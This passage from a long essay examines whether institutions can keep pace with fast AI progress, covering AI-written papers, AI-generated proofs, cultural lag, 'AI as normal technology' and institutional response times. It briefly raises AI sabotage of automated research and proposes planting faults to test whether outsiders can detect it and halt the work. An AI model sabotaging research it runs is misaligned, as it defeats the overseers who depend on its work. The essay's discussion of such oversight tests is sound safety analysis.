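Groups also have to absorb information, including what their own members think. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement with the broadest predicted support and revised it after the members criticised it.

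The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. This is a small advantage, but software could serve thousands of groups at once. The system didn't check facts, though, so a group could have agreed on something false.

A larger exercise in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in 2025 was closer to a test of overload. Nearly 8,000 residents submitted about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them, and AI helped to summarise the results. No official could easily have read and compared all of this material. But the exercise had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the summaries led to better decisions.

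### More papers from the same researchers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, looked for researchers whose preprints showed signs of AI writing and studied how their output changed. After these researchers started using AI, they posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% more on SSRN (social science). They may have been about to write more anyway, so AI may not have caused the whole increase.

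The gains ranged from 23.7% to 89.3% depending on the field and the author's background, and were largest for researchers in Asia. Many of them have to publish in a second language, so some of the extra papers may contain good work that was previously too hard to write up.

Readers could cope with an increase of this size. If everyone's output rose by 36%, a researcher who wanted to cover the same share of the literature would have to spend 27% less time on each paper, or about 22 minutes instead of 30. A reliable summary could save those eight minutes.

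The effect on quality is more worrying. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing used to signal a better paper, but among papers written with AI it had come to signal a worse one. Editors and readers who once used the prose to decide quickly what deserved attention now have to examine the research itself. They might instead rely more on an author's reputation or university, which would hurt the unknown researchers AI has helped most.

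Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from changes in word frequency that by September 2024 language models had already modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers, and up to 9% in mathematics papers and the Nature journals. The overload may therefore be worst in computer science, which was growing quickly anyway. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, rose from about 11,600 for the 2025 conference to about 19,500 for 2026.

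AI can also help with reviewing. In a randomised trial covering about 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI system suggested ways to make reviewers' comments clearer and more specific, and 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. A year later, the detection company Pangram Labs estimated that 21% of the conference's reviews were entirely AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, but if that estimate is even roughly right, many reviewers have gone from using AI to improve their reviews to having it write them.

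Automated research could put far more pressure on reviewers. In March 2026, *Nature* published an account by Chris Lu and colleagues of The AI Scientist, a system that generates an idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The team picked three of its papers and submitted them to an ICLR workshop with the organisers' permission. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference does, so the score doesn't show that the system is a good scientist. But an earlier version cost only about $15 per paper, so such systems could overwhelm reviewers even if most of their papers were poor.

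### How institutions have responded

arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers in October 2025 unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It had been receiving hundreds of reviews a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. Reviews are supposed to save people from reading everything, but AI had made them so easy to write that they had become part of the overload.

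Other institutions limit how much each person can submit. In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health capped applications at six per lead researcher per year, after some people had used AI to submit dozens. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, reports a similar proposal from theoretical computer scientists. Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understood them.

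These limits make sense because AI has greatly reduced the work of writing a paper but hasn't reduced the work of judging one nearly as much. The hiring proposal is the best of them because it removes much of the reward for extra papers and gives researchers a reason to understand the ones they have.

### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

In a paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analysed 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and the scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. This is probably because AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws scientists towards established problems.

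A narrower literature could ease the overload because it is easier to follow, but it would leave more questions unexplored. The estimated narrowing is small, and it mostly reflects machine learning tools that came before chatbots. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted language models cited a wider variety of sources, including more books and more recent, less-cited papers. AI might therefore broaden what scientists read while narrowing the range of topics they study.

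### How people absorbed the refutation of a famous hypothesis

A proof is a good test of absorption because experts usually agree on whether they understand it. The best recent example concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule lists three variables with a value for each, and at least one of the three must have its listed value. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ settings to try.

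In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a constant above 0. If it is true, each extra variable multiplies the worst-case time by at least a fixed factor on average. Many proofs that other problems are hard assume this hypothesis.

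On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated algorithm that refutes it. The number of steps is roughly

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for any choice of c, but extremely slowly. If we ignore the constants and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is still about 0.66n when n is 2¹⁰⁰, and about 0.32n when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

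OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This guarantees that the conclusion follows, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, did so the next day and found that it correctly states a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also worked out that the algorithm just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. OpenAI's paper hadn't mentioned this limit, which makes the result useless for solving real problems, though it is still important in theory.

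Simpler proofs followed quickly. Two days after the announcement, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reported that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted one. Both aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest algorithm. Within four weeks, a blogger with a physics doctorate had published a rough outline of the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026). *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) then described an 18-page, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who credited the main ideas to themselves but had used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible constructions.

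This was remarkably fast, but OpenAI had given experts a head start. Before the announcement, it asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand and check the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Xu Yue (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one for release. OpenAI didn't pay them. They plan a fully human-readable proof, an online review by the end of the year and an in-person meeting in 2027. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, says OpenAI calls such experts "shepherds".

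The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture followed a similar course in November. It concerns formulas that take bits as inputs and always output a number between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if the output varies enough, at least one bit must substantially influence it. A classical computer can then imitate a quantum one on most inputs by reading the most influential bit, then the next, and so on until the answer hardly depends on the rest. For yes-or-no questions on random data, this rules out a dramatic quantum advantage in how many bits the computer has to read.

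Even the co-author of a conjecture may now have to wait for others to explain why it is true. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal version of Anthropic's Claude to prove a conjecture that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had co-authored, and told him several weeks before it announced the result. By then, four researchers at MIT and Stanford had written an explanation of the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, accepted the proof because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had understood it, but he hadn't yet understood it himself.

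### Can understanding keep up?

These two proofs got attention from some of the best people in the field. Most AI results are unlikely to get that, because there are too many of them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that only 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

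The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her first impressions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She then spent nearly all her time on the proof for several weeks, working with other leading experts and GPT-6 Astra. In early November she gave a three-hour lecture on it but didn't reach the last main part, which shows that the construction works.

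Suppose an average result took four specialists a month to understand. The October release would then take 1,488 person-months of work, or 124 person-years. The world's tens of thousands of research mathematicians could manage this once, although only a few of them have the right background for any one proof. A release of the same size every month would keep 1,488 specialists busy full-time. If the releases also doubled in size each year, about 24,000 specialists would be needed after four years. Four specialists for a month is probably too high an estimate for an average result, but even at a tenth of that, steady doubling would soon require more readers than there are. By contrast, Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

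Specialists describe the strain in similar ways. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed an AI proof of one of his favourite problems was correct, but expected to need time to digest it. In *Even more on AI and math*, another researcher suggests that the AI had pushed through complications that would have made most people look for a simpler approach. Gasarch had thought a new algorithm for multiplying matrices might be the best possible, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. OpenAI proved it about a month later, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026).

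People didn't fully understand human proofs either. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of an important proof as a student in 1985 and still having no idea why it worked. He understood it only years later, when he helped write a simpler one. He gave up on fully understanding several other famous results and trusted the experts who had read them. AI makes proofs easier to understand, because a reader who gets stuck can ask it for an explanation. Lean also makes it safer to trust a proof, at least when someone has checked the formal statement.

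AI has sped up checking mathematical results more than understanding them. If mathematicians wanted only to know which statements are true, computer-checked proofs would let them keep up with almost any number of results. But Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician William Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Understanding also lets people take an idea further. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

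Aaronson expects that mathematicians would find many new uses for the ideas in the October papers if they understood them. If AI finds those uses first, mathematics could keep advancing while people understand a shrinking share of it. For now, the limit is the number of specialists with time to read. AI has shortened the time it takes to absorb a major proof, sometimes to days or weeks, but it has increased the number of proofs by much more.

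## Must human institutions mature alongside the technology?

The speed of human readers limits how fast people understand AI's proofs, but not how fast AI produces them. Writers who think technology and society have to develop together make two different claims about such gaps, often without distinguishing them.

The predictive claim is that intelligence grows only as fast as the social systems that use it, so no sudden break will come. The normative claim is that a break could come, and that people shouldn't let the technology advance faster than they mature. For example, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, expects AI to take over AI research end to end and isn't sure that society is ready. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world can prepare, as Axios' *First look*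 (2026) reported in July.

The two claims don't support each other. If AI can't get far ahead of society, as the predictive claim holds, nobody needs to hold it back. The normative claim matters only if AI can get far ahead. Every case in which institutions fell badly behind a technology is therefore a reason to worry, but also evidence against the predictive claim.

### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn called such cases "cultural lag" in a 1922 book on social change. He distinguished material culture, such as machines and buildings, from adaptive culture, the customs and laws that people use to adjust to material conditions. He argued that material culture usually changes first, adaptive culture follows years later, and the old rules do harm in the meantime.

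Ogburn's most detailed example was industrial accidents in the United States. An injured worker had to sue the employer for negligence, which he thought was a reasonable rule when tools were simple and accidents rare. Machines made accidents common, and employers could defeat a claim by showing that the worker had accepted the risks of the job, had been partly careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's mistake. New York's labour department investigated 902 accidents and found that 44% of the victims had received nothing. Workers' compensation laws later made payment almost automatic.

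To measure the lag, Ogburn needed a date when the laws became necessary and a date when they arrived. Five states had such laws in force at the start of 1912 and 42 had them by 1921, so he chose 1915 as the date of arrival. He had no accident statistics to show when the laws became necessary, so he took the 3.5 million men who worked in industry in 1870 and assumed that about one in 1,000 died at work each year, as in his own day. That gave 3,500 deaths, which he judged enough to justify a law, and he put the need somewhere between 1850 and 1870. The lag was therefore about half a century. By the same method, about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

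The weak point is the starting date, because the data don't determine how many deaths are enough to mark the start of a lag. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept, notes that critics attacked it for this kind of subjectivity, though the concept was briefly revived when atomic power arrived. But there was a lag even if Ogburn's dates are disputed. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, about thirty years before most American states, so the machines alone didn't determine the length of the delay. Ogburn blamed it partly on state legislatures that met only every two years, and partly on the fact that the people who needed the laws wouldn't be the ones paying for them. The second reason was probably more important, since 37 states passed laws within about ten years once a few had led the way.

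American industry grew without laws to protect its workers. It did need companies that could organise factories, and Ogburn expected institutions so close to the machinery to adapt quickly. The claim that technology depends on mature institutions is therefore plausible only for the institutions that put it to use. A shortage of these slows the technology down. When protective institutions are lacking, the technology advances anyway and more people get hurt.

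Ogburn also expected the strain to grow. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he thought that inventions tend to accumulate exponentially because each one can combine with those that already exist. If so, institutions that always take the same number of years to respond will face more change each time.

### Engelbart and the human version of the loop

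The engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, wanted to speed up human problem-solving. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) argued that the complexity of humanity's problems was growing faster than population and output, and that solutions were becoming more urgent.

He didn't measure complexity, so the claim is unproven, but complexity could plausibly grow this fast. Among 1,000 people or organisations there are 499,500 pairs that might affect each other, and doubling the membership roughly quadruples that number, to almost 2 million. Most pairs never interact, though, and institutions such as markets and local governments exist partly so that they don't have to.

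Engelbart thought that a person's intelligence was unlikely to be what limited their effectiveness. People also depend on four kinds of aid, which he called augmentation means:

- artifacts, such as pencils and computers;
- language, including the concepts people think with;
- methodology, the procedures they use to solve problems;
- training in how to use the other three.

Tools and the practices of the people who use them change each other, a process Engelbart called co-evolution. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. At first it would just save typing. But a writer who could easily rearrange a draft might start by writing down thoughts in any order, then keep more elaborate files, and then take on problems that used to be too tangled to handle. Co-evolution usually happens slowly, as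 slightly better products reach the market, but Engelbart thought deliberate research could make it much faster.

Engelbart wanted to go for the quickest gains first and use them to make further gains, so he planned to start by helping computer programmers, who could build better tools for everyone, including themselves. He later divided an organisation's work into three levels. In a hospital, for example, treating patients would be an A activity and reducing infections a B activity. Finding out which ways of reducing infections work best, so that the next improvement goes faster, would be a C activity. The Doug Engelbart Institute describes this third level as "improving how we improve" and expects its benefits to compound.

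This is Good's loop with people in it, so it faces the same test of whether each gain makes the next one come faster. Engelbart's laboratory demonstrated the mouse, clickable links and shared on-screen editing in 1968, and all three later spread around the world. But Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity in the United States kept falling over the same decades. It might have fallen even more without these tools, but they clearly didn't start a runaway acceleration.

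Training is probably a large part of the reason. Everyone who wants to use a new method has to learn it, and the next generation has to learn it again. A copy of an AI system starts with everything the original learned. Each cycle of the human loop therefore takes much longer, and people can't shorten it nearly as far.

The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Advancing on the Co-Evolution Frontier* warns that tools can cause "de-augmentation" when they develop much faster than the practices around them. Scientific publishing already has a mild case, since AI made complex prose a misleading sign of quality before editors had anything to replace it with. The institute estimates that the human side makes up 80% to 90% of any effort to raise capability, though it doesn't explain how it got these figures. Engelbart's view supports the claim that institutions should mature alongside technology, because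 he expected tools to develop faster than institutions unless people made a deliberate effort to prevent it.

### Is intelligence a social achievement?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that every earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new way of joining minds together. Language let people build on knowledge that no individual had to rediscover. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. They expect the next explosion to grow like a city, out of billions of people and even more AI agents, rather than from a single machine that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone.

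Writing and law are convincing examples, because human brains have hardly changed since people invented them. But Evans and colleagues go too far when they say that none of the earlier explosions was an upgrade to individual brains, because brains in the human line roughly tripled in size over about three million years. They also cite the idea that primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups, but that theory links larger groups to larger brains, which are an upgrade to the individual. That link is also in doubt, because a 2017 study of more than 140 primate species by Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

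Their more original evidence comes from a study of two AI reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that the models' written reasoning often reads like a conversation between people with different viewpoints who question, check and correct one another. The researchers encouraged more of this conversation and concluded that it contributes to the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, and the behaviour increases even when trainers reward a model only for correct answers.

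This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but weak evidence that powerful AI has to be a society, because all the viewpoints came from one model running on one set of computers. A model that can criticize its own reasoning seems similar to the solitary thinker that Evans and colleagues say won't arrive.

Even if Evans and colleagues are right that intelligence is social, that doesn't mean it must grow slowly. Human societies are slow partly because people read slowly, sleep and take years to train. If 100 researchers each wrote a 10,000-word report and wanted to read all the others, each would need 66 hours at 250 words a minute, or more than a week and a half of full-time work. A language model can process that much text in minutes. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. Millions of such copies could try out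 new ways of organising themselves in an afternoon, whereas a human company might need a year for each. If intelligence comes from better organisation, this is a reason to expect a faster explosion.

A lack of diversity might limit what many copies of one model can achieve together. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, as Trammell pointed out, so a million of them may argue less usefully than a hundred people with different backgrounds. The study of reasoning models shows that one model can produce several viewpoints, but not that these differ as much as the views of separate people. This matters for how fast an intelligence explosion could happen, and researchers could test whether diversity is a limit by comparing teams of copies with teams of different models on the same problem.

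Evans and colleagues want institutions in which people and AI agents check each other, however fast the technology develops. People usually train a model to behave well by correcting its answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents. Human societies also rely on roles with fixed rules. A court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions, whoever fills them. In the similar institutions they propose, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software, and a court's AI might check whether a government agency's risk scores meet constitutional standards.

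The proposal is sensible because human officials can't inspect millions of automated decisions by hand. But a human judge who fails in a legal duty can lose a career and a reputation, and nobody knows what would serve as punishment for an AI auditor. An auditor built on the same model as the system it audits might also share its blind spots. People would still need real power to overrule and replace the AI agents in these roles, and those people would again work at human speed.

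*AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, takes the social view furthest. They think the singularity, in the sense of a break in human affairs, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. That break included the growth of markets, bureaucracies and democracies as well as new machines. These institutions compress a complicated society into something people can act on, such as a price or a census. They see language models as another technology of this kind, which compresses a huge body of text.

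Their history shows that a break need not happen overnight, but it is also a precedent for a break, one in which protective laws arrived decades late. Their account of AI has aged less well. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), they, Evans and another co-author argued that large models are not primarily agents. A year later, Evans was writing about societies of agents. Describing AI as a summary of human writing also fits poorly with a system that learns by trial and error to prove theorems that nobody had written down.

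### Slow adoption as a brake

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case for the predictive claim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which a technology changes society into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. For instance, when factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, they gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory.

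In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 talk based on the essay, Narayanan said that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each hour of work in which it was used about 25% more productive. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. They argue that how quickly a company can offer a new capability to millions of people is a poor guide to how soon those people will change the way they work.

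This argument is persuasive about the economy, but AI research is different because the company that builds a model can be its first user. It doesn't have to win customers, satisfy a regulator or wait for the public to learn anything. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had helped to build itself, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. That help came before any customer had access to the finished model. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost all of it AI.

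Anthropic's research staff estimated in March that AI had made them about four times as productive. Even if they were only twice as productive, the gain would be more than 100 times the largest figure in Narayanan's estimate for the whole economy. AI companies still have to reorganise, and Anthropic's trouble reviewing all the code that Claude writes is the kind of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But a few strongly motivated companies can change their habits faster than a whole economy.

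Narayanan replies that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to adopt it. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers had to put them on real roads, collect their mistakes and improve the cars before expanding. For the same reason, he and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. Improving an AI system's design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the system. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that self-improvement would follow the usual slow pattern.

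Whether institutions must mature alongside AI depends on the field. AI systems can learn things in a hospital or a law firm that they cannot learn in a laboratory. But a program can check a proof or a piece of code without any outside adopters, and mathematics and programming are the skills that AI research uses most. Slow adoption could still hold AI research back by reducing revenue from customers, which helps pay for the computers. Only a long shortage of funds would have this effect, however, and investors can pay in advance for adoption they expect later.

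The AI Futures Project objects more bluntly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, where it expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and to end with models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer apply. This assumes the point in dispute, because even an extremely capable system might have to wait for clinical trials or court rulings. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) points out more specifically that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that doesn't establish that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

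Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded some of this. In a footnote to their follow-up, they say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In November 2025 they also signed a joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* records that both sides would regard the next decade as anything but normal if it brought AI that can do virtually everything the best people can. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. This is a striking concession from supporters of the predictive claim, because the danger exists only if capability can rise quickly without the public's participation.

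Both sides were too cautious in expecting that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year after the statement, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their thesis concerns the effects of AI, which they expect to come slowly even if its abilities grow quickly. That reply is consistent, but it means their thesis gives little reason to doubt an explosion of ability inside a few companies.

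"AI as Normal Technology" presents its thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The follow-up says that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI system. Some of these limits, such as the time a clinical trial takes, exist whatever anyone thinks about AI. Others, such as a rule that a person must approve every loan or prison sentence, last only as long as people insist on them, and a company under pressure from competitors may stop insisting. Where the prediction depends on limits of this second kind, it will come true only if people follow the prescription.

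### Moral capacity and power

Human character, like institutions, might lag behind technology. Ogburn devoted the last part of his book to whether culture had moved too fast for people's unchanging biological nature. The psychologist Floyd Allport called this question vital in his 1924 review, *Social Change*.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu answered yes in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human moral instincts evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future. They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and their sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. These limits weren't disastrous when one person could hurt only a few others, but they are now, because technology gives small groups the power to kill millions and destroying things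 is generally easier than protecting them. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and fair, in addition to ordinary moral education.

A calculation shows the strength of this argument and its main weakness. Suppose that each person who could build a devastating weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year, independently of the others. For the last column, suppose also that moral improvement cuts this chance by a factor of ten.

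| People able to build the weapon | Chance of an attack each year | Chance after moral improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 63% |

Persson and Savulescu are right that wider access to a weapon can turn a tiny risk into a near certainty even if nobody becomes any worse. But making people ten times less likely to use it, which would be an extraordinary moral improvement, would only offset a tenfold increase in access. Keeping the weapon away from nine people in ten would reduce the risk just as much, and governments already try to restrict access to nuclear material. Software is harder to guard than uranium, so restricting access won't always work, but governments have some experience with it.

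The bioethicist John Harris objected that people who can't choose to do wrong are not free, and that better reasoning is a safer route to better conduct. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge another problem, which is that the people who would develop moral enhancement, and decide who gets it, are the same flawed people who need it. Institutions can sometimes avoid this problem. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though the threat was distant, invisible and shared by everyone, the kind people are instinctively bad at handling. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty.

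If an intelligence explosion left a few companies or governments in control of the most capable AI, the danger would depend less on the character of the average person than on the character of a few leaders and the power of others to restrain them. Making the public kinder would do little to reduce that danger. A law that lets an independent body inspect the leading companies might do more, even if people's character stayed the same.

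### What would maturity consist of?

The claim that institutions should mature alongside the technology needs a definition of maturity, because without one nobody can say whether they have kept up. Ogburn suggests defining it by how quickly laws catch up, Engelbart by how well groups think, and Persson and Savulescu by how morally good people are.

Group thinking is the easiest to study. The Doug Engelbart Institute defines "Collective IQ" as how quickly and intelligently a group makes sense of a situation, weighs its options and acts. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups various tasks and found that groups which did well on one tended to do well on the others. The members' average intelligence only weakly predicted how well a group did. Other psychologists have questioned whether the pattern is as strong as first reported, though a 2021 analysis of more than 1,300 groups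 by Woolley's team supported it. But a parliament is very different from four people solving puzzles, because it also has to deal with members who want different things.

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a mature world in which people would keep meaningful agency while living alongside AI, and rival powers would be secure enough to let this arrangement develop. These goals are reasonable but hard to measure. Two people could look at a country whose citizens follow AI advice on almost everything and disagree about whether those citizens still have meaningful agency.

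Response time is less ambitious and easier to measure. If a capability doubles every D months and an institution takes L months to respond to a problem, the capability grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/D)

The table uses three doubling times from earlier: 24 months for the number of transistors on a chip, 3.6 months for AI time horizons at their current pace, and half a month for software quality at the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' example. These measure different things, so the columns show only how much the pace matters.

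| Response time | Doubling every 24 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every half month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.03 times | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 64 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 10 times | 17 million times |

An institution that takes a year to act could cope with the past pace of progress in computer chips, but it would be far too slow in an intelligence explosion. Maturity in this sense is relative to the pace of change, so a society could keep all its good laws and wise officials and still become less mature every year as change sped up.

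Measuring the response time raises Ogburn's difficulty with the starting date again. The best remedy is to decide in advance which event will mark the start, such as a test result that obliges a company to add safeguards. That removes some of the hindsight, but people can still disagree about whether the event has happened, as Anthropic and Cotra did over the threshold for dramatic acceleration. A fast response also isn't enough, because a government can act quickly but badly.

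A general demand that humanity mature first would be hard to satisfy. Humanity would surely have failed any such test in 1945, when it acquired nuclear weapons, and it isn't obvious that it would pass one now. Waiting also has downsides, including the deaths of people whom better medicine could have saved. And if Engelbart was right about co-evolution, people learn to handle a tool largely by using it, so a society that refused all advanced AI until it was ready might never become ready.

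It makes more sense to require particular safeguards before particular capabilities. For example, before a company lets AI run most of its research without human review, it could have to show that people outside the project can detect sabotage and stop the work within a day. Inspectors could test that by planting a fault and timing the response.

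## Could institutions keep pace, or could AI progress be slowed to match them?

Requiring a safeguard to be in place before a capability arrives works only if somebody can write, pass and enforce the rule in time. In a Forethought paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a thought experiment to show how hard that could be. They imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would have walked on the moon in 1929. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months and ended with atomic bombs. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide,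 they would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If people also thought, talked and voted ten times as fast, the same history would have happened sooner. Problems arise when technology speeds up more than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version, in which technology takes the full century to develop but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would then have about a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and decide what to do about it.

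They think a century of progress in a decade is likely. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast, or roughly 25-fold a year. Once AI contributes as much as people do, combined research effort would grow at close to AI's rate. But research has diminishing returns, and they expect less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

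That difference could itself be dangerous. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses, which spread by themselves, and vaccines, which people have to make and deliver. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it eleven months later. An AI system that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only about two days, and although AI might also shorten testing and manufacturing, someone who released an AI-designed virus wouldn't need a trial, a factory or a clinic. Computer security is more balanced because software can both find and fix a flaw, though organisations still take time to install the fix.

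Some delays are purely procedural. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and that it held the meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If technology advanced ten times as fast, it would change as much in those 15 days as it now does in five months.

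### How long institutions take

Governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing in November 2026 to start developing rules. Experts now have two years to write a text, and the governments haven't decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

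AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so if the trend continued, they would grow about a hundredfold in two years (6.7 doublings). The best models would go from 27-hour tasks to tasks of about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work, before the experts finished drafting. The table shows the same calculation for other deadlines.

| Step | Time it takes | Growth in time horizons |
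|---|---|---|
| New York: a developer reports a serious safety incident | 72 hours | 1.02 times |
| California: a developer reports a serious safety incident | 15 days | 1.1 times |
| White House accord: from signing to the deadline for hiring auditors | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| New York: from signing the law to its taking effect | 1 year | 10 times |
| European Union: postponement of the first duties for high-risk AI | 16 months | 22 times |
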